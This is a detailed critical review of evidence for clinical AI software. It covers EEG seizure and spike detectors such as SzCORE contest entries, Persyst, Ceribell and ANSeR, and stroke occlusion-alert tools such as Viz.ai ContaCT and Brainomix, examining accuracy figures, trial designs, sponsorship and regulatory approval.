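All five of the top programs scored zero on the same 15 patients, 23% of the total. Dan and colleagues attribute this to unusual EEG patterns in those patients that no entry had learned to recognise. The programs also missed short seizures more often. Seizures found by fewer than a quarter of the programs lasted a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those found by more than three quarters. Only one of the 398 seizures was missed by every program, but this is less impressive because some programs, like STORM, mark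 something every five minutes.

For 91% of the false detections, fewer than a quarter of the programs marked the same event, so most false alarms came from quirks of individual programs rather than from misleading signals that would trigger any program. This suggests that requiring several programs to agree would remove many false alarms.

It is uncertain which program is best. SeizureTransformer has the highest average F1 score, but it came ninth when the organisers ranked the programs on each patient and averaged the ranks. It does very well on some patients and finds no seizures in others. HySEIZa, whose first version had an F1 score of 24%, came first by rank, but the difference between the two programs was not statistically significant.

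The winner's score also changed between versions of the report. Dan and colleagues first gave it an F1 score of 43% and a precision of 45%. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 gives 32% and 29%, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate. The likely cause is a change in the calculation, as the organisers now set precision to zero for patients in whom a program marked nothing. SeizureTransformer's score on the SeizeIT1 recordings fell similarly, from the 45.5% that *LookAroundNet* quotes from the SzCORE platform to 36% in the newer report. EventNet marks so much that it presumably leaves few patients without a mark, and its score stayed at 22%.

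### Whether the winner surpassed earlier software

According to the abstract of the first version, "the best algorithm in this contest surpassed prior methods", a comparison that includes commercial systems. The claim is partly justified for research software, because three previously published networks, EventNet, EEGWaveNet and the Zhu transformer, scored 14%, 2% and 19% on the same Danish recordings.

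Dan and colleagues also compare the winner with the best entry in the 2020 Neureka contest, which found 12% of seizures with 1.44 false positives a day. That contest used different recordings, applied the stricter time-aligned scoring and penalised the use of extra channels. An entry built for those rules might have done much better under SzCORE's rules.

However, the report cites a 2021 comparison by Koren and colleagues in which encevis 1.7, an earlier version of the Austrian commercial program, had an F1 score of 44.1%, higher than both the winner's 32% and the original 43%. Commercial programs in that comparison found 68% to 81% of seizures. If encevis was in that range, its F1 score implies a precision of about 30% to 33%, close to the winner's, with roughly twice the sensitivity.

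Encevis was tested on different patients under slightly more permissive scoring, which could account for some of its lead. The size of this effect is unknown because no one has published Encevis's score on the Danish recordings. The contest therefore provides no evidence that research software had overtaken commercial software, and the cited figures suggest it had not.

All the contest's recordings came from one centre, so a peculiarity of its patients, amplifier or readers could have influenced the ranking. Dan and colleagues partly addressed this concern by running the open-source entries on other collections. The ranking on SeizeIT1, which also consists of continuous monitoring, was very similar (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order), and 11 of 13 programs moved by no more than two places. On the Temple recordings the correlation was only 0.54, so a high place there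 is a weak guide to performance on a monitoring unit. *DANCE* (2026) reports the best result so far on the Temple seizure recordings, but its method still needs to be tested on recordings from continuous monitoring.

Ceribell paid for the cash prizes for the two best programs. According to Dan and colleagues, the company gave up any control over how the competition was organised and claimed no intellectual property. Its own detector did not compete, and the organisers scored the entries automatically against annotations made beforehand, so the sponsorship is unlikely to have affected the results.

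### Poor electrodes and changed filters

Mohammadi and Zarei tested how seizure detectors perform when the EEG recording gets worse. Their framework, RobustSeiz, alters the EEG before passing it to the unmodified detector. They applied 36 alterations, including lost electrodes, different filters, mains hum and noise from poor electrode contact, to recordings from three public collections. They tested four detectors, each only on collections it had not been trained on.

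Of 288 combinations, 89 clearly lowered the F1 score. The worst realistic case was poor electrode contact, which adds slow, wandering voltages. With noise of up to 200 microvolts on the Temple recordings, SeizureTransformer's sensitivity fell from 57% to 6%. Its false alarms also fell to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would see few alarms and might think the patient was doing well. Noise of this size is severe, and the F1 score dropped by only 0.07 at 50 microvolts and by 0.30 at 100.

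The cause lies in a routine preparation step. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the signal varies, to put all patients on a common scale. Noise increases this divisor, and the brain signal shrinks by a factor of

g = 1 ÷ √(1 + σₙ² ÷ σₛ²)

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₛ that of the EEG. If the noise varies twice as much as the EEG, g is 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45. A later filter removes most of the slow noise, but the seizure stays at less than half its proper size. Filtering before scaling should largely prevent this, and Mohammadi and Zarei recommend it. It would not solve everything, because EventNet does no scaling and its sensitivity still fell from 64% to 24%.

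Filter settings can help one program and harm another. Limiting the Siena recordings to 0.5–40 Hz raised EventNet's F1 score from 0.46 to 0.61, because EventNet has no filter of its own. A 1–40 Hz filter lowered SeizureTransformer's score on Temple data by 0.18. A 50 Hz notch filter did almost no harm. But the framework added only 60 Hz hum, so it did not test how Europe's 50 Hz hum affects a program that filters out 60 Hz.

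Accuracy on clean recordings did not predict which programs would stay accurate on degraded ones. EventNet was the most accurate on clean Temple data, with an F1 score of 0.71, but its score fell by 0.33 when electrode contact was poor. Researchers measured the certainty of two detectors and found it was not a reliable warning that performance had dropped. It fell in only 13 of the 53 cases where performance did. Under electrode noise, the detectors became slightly more certain because they more confidently classified seizures as normal background.

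All the alterations are simulated, and their strengths are based on general knowledge of EEG equipment rather than measurements on wards. The results therefore show how a detector can fail, but not how often it will. The maker of a cleared device could run the same kind of test before each release, and a hospital could reasonably ask for the results.

### More context and more varied training

Detectors usually classify a short window of EEG on its own, whereas a neurologist also looks at what came before and after. *LookAroundNet* tests a network that classifies 16 seconds of EEG using the 32 seconds on either side as context. The extra context improved the F1 score, with little further gain beyond about 128 seconds in total. Context from before the window worked about as well as context from after it, which is useful for bedside alarms because waiting for later EEG delays the alert.

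Averaging three versions of the network, each with a different context, helped more than lengthening the context. On SeizeIT1, false positives fell from 1.7 to 0.4 a day, while sensitivity fell from 58.5% to 49.0%. The drop in false positives fits the contest's finding that programs seldom make the same false detections.

| Test recordings | F1 of the combined network | Sensitivity | False positives a day |
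|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 77.8% | 69.2% | 3.4 |
| Siena | 68.5% | 62.7% | 0.8 |
| SeizeIT1 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 0.4 |
| Kvikna, recorded at home | 31.2% | 38.4% | 2.5 |

The researchers had trained the network on Temple recordings and on home recordings from the Icelandic company Kvikna Medical. The home training set covers nearly 600 days, but they used only the small fraction of hours that contained a seizure. Adding the home recordings gave better results across the test sets than adding Siena or SeizeIT1, probably because they contributed far more patients and seizures. The home recordings were still the hardest test. A few recordings with loose electrodes and other faults produced a large share of the false positives. Some of the other false positives were real seizures that the experts had missed, so the true precision is somewhat higher than the figure in the table.

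A seizure has to fill more than half of the 16 seconds to count, so the network cannot find seizures shorter than eight seconds. About 15% of the seizures in the Temple test set are that short. During part of the study, one of the two researchers worked for a company with the same owners as Kvikna Medical. The researchers ran the tests themselves, and their results do not include the network's score on the Danish recordings.

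Such a test is possible because Dan and colleagues have kept the contest open as a permanent platform. According to its public instructions, a developer submits a program package and a short description, automatic checks verify them, and the platform runs the program and adds its scores to a public website. Hospitals can contribute their own private recordings. The instructions mention no limit on repeat entries, so a team could tune its program to the test set by submitting many versions and keeping the best, even without receiving the recordings. Adding new recordings from time to time would reduce this risk.

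Researchers are beginning to score AI agents that read EEG in a similar way. *EEGAgentBench* applies SzCORE's default rules through its own software and calls the result "SzCORE-style", which is a sensible caution given the change in the winner's score.

### Why cleared devices' figures are not comparable

Ceribell's 2025 FDA file gives a sensitivity of about 94% and four false positives a day. The contest winner found 37% of seizures and made 1.34 false positives a day. The two tests measured different things, so these figures do not show that the commercial detector is more than twice as good at finding seizures.

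The first difference is in the patients. Everyone in the Danish set had at least one seizure that was visible on both the EEG and video. Ceribell's 1,701 patients had 346 seizure episodes, so at least 79% of them had none, and the recordings came from ordinary hospital use of its headband. Patients without seizures add hours in which a program can raise false alarms but cannot miss a seizure.

The definition of a seizure differs too. At its lowest level, Ceribell counts an episode only when seizures fill 10% of a window, which is probably 30 seconds in five minutes. An isolated 20-second seizure would therefore count in the contest but not in Ceribell's test. Since the contest programs mostly missed the shorter seizures, leaving out the shortest would probably have raised their sensitivity. Ceribell's experts also judged only the recordings from ten electrodes, whereas the Danish experts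 had video and the full set of electrodes.

Different counting rules add to the difference between the results. Ceribell pooled the episodes of all its patients, while Dan and colleagues averaged the patients' scores. Each of the 15 patients on whom the leading programs scored zero therefore counted as much as a patient with many detected seizures. Ceribell has not published its matching rule, so nobody outside the company can convert its result into a SzCORE score.

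A fair comparison would run the cleared and the research programs on the same continuous recordings. These should come from consecutive patients, including intensive care patients and people without seizures, at several hospitals that supplied no training data. Readers who had not seen any program's output would mark the seizures from the full EEG and video. To test programs designed for a headband, either patients would wear the headband and the full set of electrodes at once, or testers would use only the matching electrodes from the full recording, which is easier but misses any faults in the headband itself.

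The testers would also have to compare sensitivity at the same false positive rate, because each maker sets its threshold differently. At about 13 or 14 false positives a day, S4Seizure found 56% of seizures in the contest and DeepSOZ-HEM, another entry, found 58%. This comparison is more useful than their F1 scores. The test would need many patients, because the contest's 65 were too few to separate its leading programs statistically.

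Much of this is already possible for programs that read a full set of electrodes, such as encevis and Persyst. The SzCORE platform accepts sealed packages, so a company could enter without disclosing its code. No 2025 entry carried the name of a cleared product. Companies have little reason to volunteer, since neither the FDA nor a notified body requires a public ranking and competitors could quote a poor result. A hospital or health service would change that by making entry a condition of purchase.

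## What the software does in hospital use

Most tests of Persyst's spike detector have used recordings chosen because many contained spikes. Cook and colleagues instead ran Persyst 15 on every fully reported routine EEG that the Walton Centre in Liverpool recorded between June 2024 and February 2025. Half of the recordings lasted 30 minutes or less, and in about three quarters of cases the doctor ordered the EEG because the diagnosis was uncertain.

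### Persyst 15 on 484 ordinary EEGs

The final clinical reports recorded spikes in 53 of the 484 EEGs, or 11%. Persyst 15 has three sensitivity settings, preset by the manufacturer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Cook and colleagues give.

| Setting | Flagged, with spikes (of 53) | Flagged, without spikes (of 431) | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
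| Low | 24 | 57 | 29.6% | 92.8% |
| Medium (default) | 43 | 173 | 19.9% | 96.3% |
| High | 52 | 307 | 14.5% | 99.2% |

At the default setting, sensitivity was 81.1% and specificity 59.9%. The software flagged 216 recordings, of which 43, or one in five, contained spikes. The published confidence interval for sensitivity, 77.6% to 84.6%, is too narrow. It matches a calculation based on all 484 recordings, but sensitivity depends only on the 53 with spikes. An interval based on those 53 runs from about 69% to 89%.

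The false flags had no obvious pattern that would help a reader discount them. Their rate did not differ significantly by age, sex, earlier epilepsy diagnosis or whether the EEG was otherwise normal.

Cook and colleagues consider the software a good way to rule out spikes, and suggest that doctors could skip the manual review of some unflagged EEGs. The negative predictive value of 96.3% is less impressive than it looks, because 89% of the recordings had no spikes. If the hospital had skipped all 268 unflagged recordings at the default setting, it would have missed 10 of the 53 patients with spikes. At the high setting, it would have skipped only 125 recordings and missed one patient, which is a much better trade-off. Someone would still have to check the EEGs for other abnormalities, since the clinical reports noted slowing or some other abnormality without spikes in a quarter of the recordings.

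### How the share of abnormal recordings changes precision

Precision can be calculated for any clinic from three numbers:

precision = (sensitivity × share with spikes) ÷ (sensitivity × share with spikes + (1 − specificity) × share without spikes)

If half of the 484 recordings had contained spikes, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the software would have flagged 196 of the 242 recordings with spikes and 97 of the 242 without. Its precision would have been 67% instead of 20%. In the 2017 study in which Persyst passed a "statistical Turing test", 35 of the 40 recordings contained spikes. With that mix, the Liverpool sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 93%.

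The choice of recordings affects sensitivity and specificity, so correcting for the share of abnormal recordings isn't enough. Earlier studies that, like the Liverpool one, scored whole recordings or long excerpts found sensitivities of 95% to 100%, well above 81%, and specificities of 3% to 88%. The lowest specificity came from a study in which every EEG contained suspicious-looking sharp waves, which made it harder than ordinary practice. Cook and colleagues report that in a 2021 study of 8 abnormal and 11 normal recordings, Persyst found all the abnormal ones. Its specificity was 58%, close to the Liverpool result, but 11 normal recordings are too few for a reliable estimate.

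If a precision figure comes from a preselected collection of recordings, a clinic should recalculate it for its own patients and check that the normal recordings in the test resemble its own.

### Seizure alerts in emergency and intensive care

Point-of-care EEG raises the same problem, because few of the patients tested are having seizures. Kamousi, Karunakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, tested an early version of Ceribell's algorithm on stored recordings from 353 adults at six US hospitals. Several of the researchers worked for Ceribell. At least two neurologists read each recording, and they found seizures in 17 patients, nine of whom had status epilepticus.

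At a seizure burden of 10%, the algorithm detected seizures with 88% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Luo and colleagues quote these as figures for status epilepticus, but both cover all 17 patients with seizures. Of the 151 patients the algorithm flagged at that level, 15 (about 10%) had seizures. At 90%, the only level that triggered an alert in this version, it flagged 33 patients, including all nine with status epilepticus. Of the other 24, 21 had what the researchers call highly epileptiform patterns, which are abnormal rhythms that fall short of a seizure but that doctors sometimes treat.

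Later studies, three of them with roughly consecutive patients, allow a comparison at the 90% level. *Rapid Electroencephalography and Artificial Intelligence* (Richard, Schriger and Weingrow, 2024) enrolled emergency patients in Los Angeles with unexplained changes in mental state and had no outside funding. *AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital* (Shivamurthy, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed three months of patients and received funding from Ceribell. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) used consecutive recordings from three hospital systems, and its research team included Ceribell employees.

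| Study | Link to Ceribell | Recordings | Status epilepticus | Alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamousi and colleagues | Employees among the authors | 353 | 9 | 33 | 9 |
| Richard and colleagues | None | 108 | 3 (including any seizure) | 5 | 2 |
| Shivamurthy and colleagues | Funding | 166 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Alsherbini and colleagues | Employees among the authors | 604 | 8 | 43 | 7 |

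Across the four studies, 19 of 87 alerts were correct, or about one in five. The last study also counted positive results from Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor as alerts, which may have added a few false ones.

A small improvement in specificity makes a large difference when the condition is this rare. The review *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a test on 665 recordings from 11 hospitals in which a new version of the algorithm raised specificity from 94% to 97%. Sensitivity stayed at 95%, and precision rose from 32% to 53%.

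Alsherbini and colleagues argue that most of the 36 wrong alerts in their study were not false alarms in a clinical sense, because nearly all of those EEGs were abnormal. The argument is good for the 3 recordings with short seizures and the 17 with highly epileptiform patterns, which a neurologist would want to see soon. It is weak for the 13 that showed only marked slowing, because slowing is common in very ill patients, whatever the cause, and does not by itself call for antiseizure drugs.

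The number of correct alerts in their study is also uncertain. Between 4 and 18 of the 604 patients were judged to have status epilepticus, depending on which three of the five main reviewers formed the majority. The majority of all reviewers identified eight cases, of which one reviewer found one, another found all eight, and the algorithm found seven. A hospital that relies on one remote reader at night therefore can't assume that the reader would find more cases than the software, although most of the reviewers raised far fewer false alarms.

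### What the independent studies add

In the Los Angeles study, the software missed one of the three patients with seizures, a sensitivity of 66.7%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm* (Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues, 2025), which also had no funding, reviewed 83 consecutive recordings from a small Virginia hospital without a neurologist. Six of the patients had seizures. Neither study is large enough to measure sensitivity reliably, so the evidence that the software rarely misses status epilepticus comes mainly from studies with company authors or funding. False-alarm results were roughly similar across the two kinds of study, with specificity at the 90% level of 97% in both independent studies and 93% to 94% in the two large studies with company authors.

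Larger tests without Ceribell employees would be most useful for estimating sensitivity. The best candidate so far is a study of 235 recordings at three Yale-affiliated hospitals. Three reviewers read all consecutive recordings from November 2019 to February 2021 without seeing the software's output, according to Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025). Luo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79% for patients whose seizure burden exceeded 10% in the first two hours.

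The Virginia study is most useful for explaining false alarms. At least 39 of the 83 patients were awake and in their usual mental state, which made silent seizures unlikely. At levels between 20% and 90%, the software mistook blinking, chewing and poor electrode contact for seizures. Above 90%, it mistook large slow waves in the background for seizures. Sheikh and colleagues planned to change the electronic order form, steer doctors towards high-risk patients, and teach the staff who order the test. Selecting patients better would raise precision without changing the algorithm.

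### Speed, transfers, drugs and outcomes

Point-of-care EEG shortens the wait for a recording. Luo and colleagues report that a community hospital cut its median time to EEG from 562 to 74 minutes after nurses began applying the headband. In a study of 164 patients in several intensive care units and emergency departments, the median was 5 minutes with point-of-care EEG and 239 with the usual service. Neither result depended on AI. In the second study, staff listened to the EEG through a function that turns it into sound, and doctors changed their planned treatment in a fifth of cases.

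Studies of transfers also mostly measure the effect of the headband rather than the software. Doctors at one community hospital cancelled 31 of 33 planned transfers for suspected seizures after a rapid EEG. Ward, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and impact of a point of care electroencephalography platform*, estimated that their hospital would avoid about 11 transfers a year. Luo and colleagues put the gain at $13,936 per avoided transfer and the system's fixed cost at $119,700 a year. If the gain excludes that fixed cost, the hospital would need to avoid about nine transfers a year to break even, so a smaller hospital might lose money. Conventional EEG later found seizures in 2 of 83 patients.

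The evidence on drug treatment is more mixed. In a pooled analysis of four studies with 298 patients, the share who received unnecessary antiseizure drugs was 26 percentage points lower with point-of-care EEG. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 50 points, and results varied widely between the studies. The pooled data cannot separate the software's effect from that of an earlier EEG. In a study of 157 emergency patients whose doctors did have Ceribell's algorithm, doctors stepped up drug treatment in 52% of patients with epileptiform activity and 25% of those without. This suggests that doctors act on the result, but it does not show that patients did better.

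No completed randomised trial has shown that rapid EEG, with or without AI, reduces deaths or disability, according to Luo and colleagues. In a non-randomised comparison of 283 intensive care patients, those who had rapid EEG stayed in intensive care for a median of 3.9 days, against 8.0 for the others. The study did not use the seizure detection software and found no difference in deaths. In a randomised trial of remotely read EEG, continuous recording detected more seizures than routine recording, but deaths and disability were similar.

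Ceribell's best evidence on outcomes is an association between higher seizure burden and death or severe disability. The company's newsletter, *Brain Matters* (2026), describes the study, in which researchers, some from Ceribell, retrospectively ran the algorithm on 359 recordings from three hospitals. The result shows that the algorithm measures something related to how ill patients are. Because severe brain injury causes both seizures and disability, the study does not establish that treating seizures sooner would prevent disability.

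### The ANSeR trial in newborns

The strongest study design so far comes from neonatal care. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition (ANSeR) at eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The researchers enrolled 264 babies born at or near term who had seizures or were at high risk of them, and analysed 258. All the babies had continuous EEG. For half, a bedside laptop also showed the probability of a seizure in real time and sounded an alarm when it passed 0.5.

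The trial measured whether staff recognised seizures with and without the software's help. Each hour, the bedside team recorded whether they had seen a seizure. Two experts later marked seizures on the whole EEG without knowing which group the baby was in, and a seizure counted if their marks overlapped by at least 30 seconds. The trial had two sets of primary outcomes, one measured per baby and one per hour.

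| | With ANSeR | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff wrongly identified | 15 of 96 | 10 of 92 |
| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) |
| Babies without seizures who received an unnecessary antiseizure drug | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

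The software did not help staff find which babies had seizures. The differences in the first two rows favour care without it, but chance could explain them. Staff with the software did recognise a larger share of the hours with seizures, by 20.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 37.1), though the trial was designed to detect a difference of 25 points. Recognising these hours matters because the total amount of seizure activity is linked to later development.

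The gain was larger at weekends, when staff recognised 73% of seizure hours with the software and 37% without. Pavel and colleagues suggest that this is because hospitals have fewer EEG specialists at weekends, and that less experienced units might benefit more. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers made the weekend comparison after the trial, and it is based on 23 babies. There was no similar difference between day and night, although one might also expect fewer specialists at night.

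The trial by Pavel and colleagues can't rule out that the software more than doubled the rate of unnecessary drug treatment among babies without seizures. The rate was 6.1 percentage points higher with the software, with an interval from −0.3 to 13.5. Pavel and colleagues conclude that the software did not lead to unnecessary treatment, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

Wellcome, Science Foundation Ireland and Nihon Kohden, which made the EEG monitors used with the software, paid for the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

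In 2024, Spagnoli and Pisani still described ANSeR as the only published multi-centre randomised trial of neonatal seizure detection. Companies have since proceeded without another such trial. According to MedTech Dive, Ceribell planned to use case studies to persuade neonatal units to adopt its infant detector, which the FDA cleared on the basis of stored recordings. The company had around 200 customers with such units and put the market for newborns and children at $400 million. A case study can show that an alert came early for one baby, but it can't show how many babies received drugs because of false alerts. ANSeR excluded babies below 36 weeks, the group in which Ceribell's detector made the most false detections.

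### REAL-ASE and the implanted EEG

*Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a prospective study, run at several UK hospitals, of people living at home with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons place a small two-channel EEG recorder, made by the Danish company UNEEG, under the skin of 33 adults, who wear it for six months. Software marks possible seizures, technicians remove the false ones, and the patient's doctor receives a weekly report.

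The study is not randomised. It mainly tests whether the recorder counts seizures better than the patient's diary, and there is good reason to expect that it will. In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, ten patients with the same kind of implant had 754 seizures on the EEG over about 15 months, and the diaries missed 52% of them.

The design favours the recorder. Experts will set the true seizure count by reading the EEG from the same implant, so a seizure that its two channels miss will not count against it, even if the patient noted it in the diary. The researchers will compare the participants' quality of life with that of patients from an earlier trial, who may differ in other ways.

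Technicians will have a lot of work. In an earlier test on nine people, the software found 89% of seizures and made 5.5 false detections a day, or about 1,000 per patient over six months. McWilliam and colleagues note that British neurologists do not routinely train in EEG, so they may depend on specialists to check the recordings.

The National Institute for Health Research, a public body, funds REAL-ASE, but two of the researchers work for UNEEG, and a UNEEG manager monitors the study's conduct. The study received ethical approval in July 2023. Its protocol appeared in June 2025, and no results seem to have been published by early December 2026.

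### Alarms, trust and reading time

The number of false alarms depends on the threshold and on how many patients a unit monitors. For ten patients on Ceribell's 2025 detector, the false positive rates in its FDA file imply about 42 false alerts a day at the lowest alert level and 10 at the highest. In earlier tests, the ANSeR software found 75% of seizures with 0.36 false alarms an hour at a threshold of 0.3, and 53% with 0.04 an hour, or about one a day, at 0.5. The researchers chose 0.5 because they feared that staff would lose confidence in the software and silence the alarm. Staff can also overlook a correct alarm. In the ANSeR group, the team missed six babies with seizures, although the alarm had sounded for four of them.

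A hospital can reduce the harm from false alerts by deciding in advance how staff should respond to each level of seizure burden. At the hospital that Shivamurthy and colleagues studied, staff treat a patient based on the software's result only if the burden reaches 90% and they already strongly suspect seizures, and they call neurology at the same time. All other results go to a neurologist for urgent or routine review. The one patient with status epilepticus received intravenous drugs within 30 minutes of passing 90%.

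When the software flags a harmless sharp wave, the reader may accept it as a spike. This mistake, called over-reading, is a known cause of wrong epilepsy diagnoses. In Liverpool, the software at its default setting flagged 173 patients who had no spikes. If readers had accepted one in 20 of those flags, about nine patients would have had a false report of spikes, compared with 43 patients with correct reports.

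Cook and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians had little trust in Persyst, and suggest this is partly because four in five of its flags were wrong. Persyst does not publish how version 15 reaches its results, so a doctor can't find out why it flagged a recording. Low trust is reasonable and protects patients from over-reading, but it also means staff may ignore correct flags. Some developers share this caution. In *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm*, a reply to critics, Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) agreed that AI is not ready to replace neurologists and said they had never designed Ceribell's algorithm to do so.

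An expert who reviews the software's marks removes most of the false ones. In the 2022 study of 60 short EEGs, an expert who checked only the marks was about as accurate overall as one who read everything, and significantly faster. But the time saved on a 20-minute recording is small, and the reader must still report everything else in the EEG. Cook and colleagues did not measure reading time, and they warn that many false marks could lengthen it.

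Software can save more time on long recordings. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, experts using software needed only 9 to 15 minutes to review each day of recording, but they missed about one in eight of the clear seizure patterns identified by conventional reading with no time limit (mean sensitivity 86.8%).

Alsherbini and colleagues simulated a stricter division of labour, in which experts judge only the recordings that the software flagged for status epilepticus. The experts' sensitivity stayed the same and their specificity improved. They would have read 43 recordings instead of 604, but nobody would have looked at the one case of status epilepticus that the software missed, or at the patients with shorter seizures whom it did not flag.

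## How stroke, autism and dementia software was approved and tested

Stroke software reached the American market on accuracy figures similar to those for seizure detectors, but researchers have since tested it in a randomised trial and across whole hospital networks. Software for autism and dementia is used for slower decisions, and its makers have mainly tested whether it agrees with specialists.

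### ContaCT and the blocked artery

In a large vessel occlusion, a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Specialists can pull the clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy), and the sooner they start, the more brain they save. Viz.ai's ContaCT analyses CT angiograms, which are CT scans taken with dye in the arteries. According to Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, the software measures how far the dye extends along the large vessels. If the dye-filled length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the software sends an alert to a specialist's phone. Radiologists read every scan as before.

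Viz.ai's stroke software had no earlier equivalent, so the company filed a De Novo request in September 2017, which the FDA granted 137 days later. The main test used 300 stored angiograms from two US sites, about half of which showed an occlusion. Neuroradiologists judged each scan, and another settled any disagreement. Sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). Viz.ai could exclude scans with metal artefacts, missing slices or badly timed dye, so the results apply only to good-quality scans.

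ContaCT's precision is about 89% when half the scans show an occlusion, but occlusions are less common among ordinary stroke patients. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* tested a rival product, RAPID LVO, on consecutive patients and found 96% sensitivity, 85% specificity and a precision of only 53%. Those figures imply that about 15% of the patients had an occlusion. At that share, ContaCT's precision would be about 60%.

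Viz.ai also compared how quickly ContaCT and radiologists notified a specialist of an occlusion. ContaCT took an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan, and radiologists took 58.7 minutes. The comparison covers only 44 patients, about a third of those in whom the software found an occlusion, because most radiology reports did not record the time of the call. The FDA acknowledged that this could bias the result but considered the 51-minute gap too large for bias to explain. To judge the benefit to patients, it relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds 4.2 days of healthy life.

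### The special controls for triage software

The FDA's decision opened the 510(k) route to later triage programs. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) requires a maker to show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a specialist reviews the scan. The test data must include enough patients from important subgroups, including those scanned on different equipment, to give a confidence interval for each. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail.

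Under the same order, the software may not point to a place in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and the usual reading remains the default for every patient. Under the FDA's product code definition, the software also passes on nothing from its analysis except the triage or notification.

As with wearable seizure monitors, the rules set no minimum accuracy. They do require results broken down by equipment, which the rules for EEG software do not. Viz.ai's device led to this requirement, but its public summary gives no results by scanner.

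### A randomised trial in Houston

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of Viz.ai's software at four stroke centres in one Houston health system. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software's alerts and the hospitals switch them on one after another in random order. The steps were six weeks apart, and the researchers put the academic hospital last instead of randomising its place because it had so many trainees to prepare. The design guards against crediting the software with improvements that hospitals were making anyway, a common error in before-and-after studies.

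The trial included 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy, 140 before the switch and 103 after. The time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Also adjusting for calendar time hardly changed the estimate but widened the interval to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. Four hospitals are few for such a design, and the wider interval is the more cautious one to use.

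Alerts came 51 minutes sooner in the FDA file, but treatment started 11 minutes sooner in the Houston trial. The most likely reason for the difference is that stroke teams don't wait for the radiologist's call, and much of the remaining time is spent assembling staff and moving the patient. The hospitals also got a messaging system along with the alerts, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Since it counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, it also can't show how many occlusions the software missed or how many false alerts staff received.

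At 90 days, 42% of patients treated after the switch were living independently, compared with 32% before. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with considerable harm or a large benefit. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly achieve, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The later group had fewer clots in the internal carotid artery and slightly better first scans, so differences between the patients may explain the drop.

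### Stroke software across England

The largest study is English. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, used the national stroke register to follow 26 hospitals that installed Brainomix 360 Stroke, a British product, and the 81 other hospitals that admit stroke patients. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the rest. (The patient counts printed beside the two later rates work out at 4.9% and 2.7%, so there is a small error somewhere.)

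NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports the doubling at the 26 hospitals. Much of that increase would probably have happened without the software. If those hospitals had improved at the same rate as the others, they would have reached about 3.7%. The remaining 0.9 percentage points reflect the software and any other differences between the two groups. The hospitals were not chosen at random, and those that volunteer for an evaluation may be keener to improve. But 69% of the comparison hospitals had also adopted stroke AI by the end, which would make the software's effect look smaller than it was.

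At the 26 hospitals, staff used the software for 54% of patients. Those patients were more likely to have a thrombectomy (odds ratio 1.57, or 1.29 in an analysis that balanced the two groups more closely). Patients who needed a transfer left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes with the software and 192 without. Slightly more patients had a good outcome at discharge with the software (47.1% against 45.6%), and 10.5% of patients in both groups died in hospital. Doctors may have used the software mainly where thrombectomy already looked likely, which statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for.

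Four of the researchers work for Brainomix, although an independent evaluation body and clinicians did the analysis. In summer 2024, before the paper appeared, NHS England put AI decision support into every stroke centre in the country, so a trial there can no longer use hospitals without it for comparison.

### Results from 2026

Later studies differ on how much time the software saves. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* followed 970 thrombectomy patients at a Gothenburg hospital. The median time from scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 to 35 minutes after the hospital's region introduced Brainomix.

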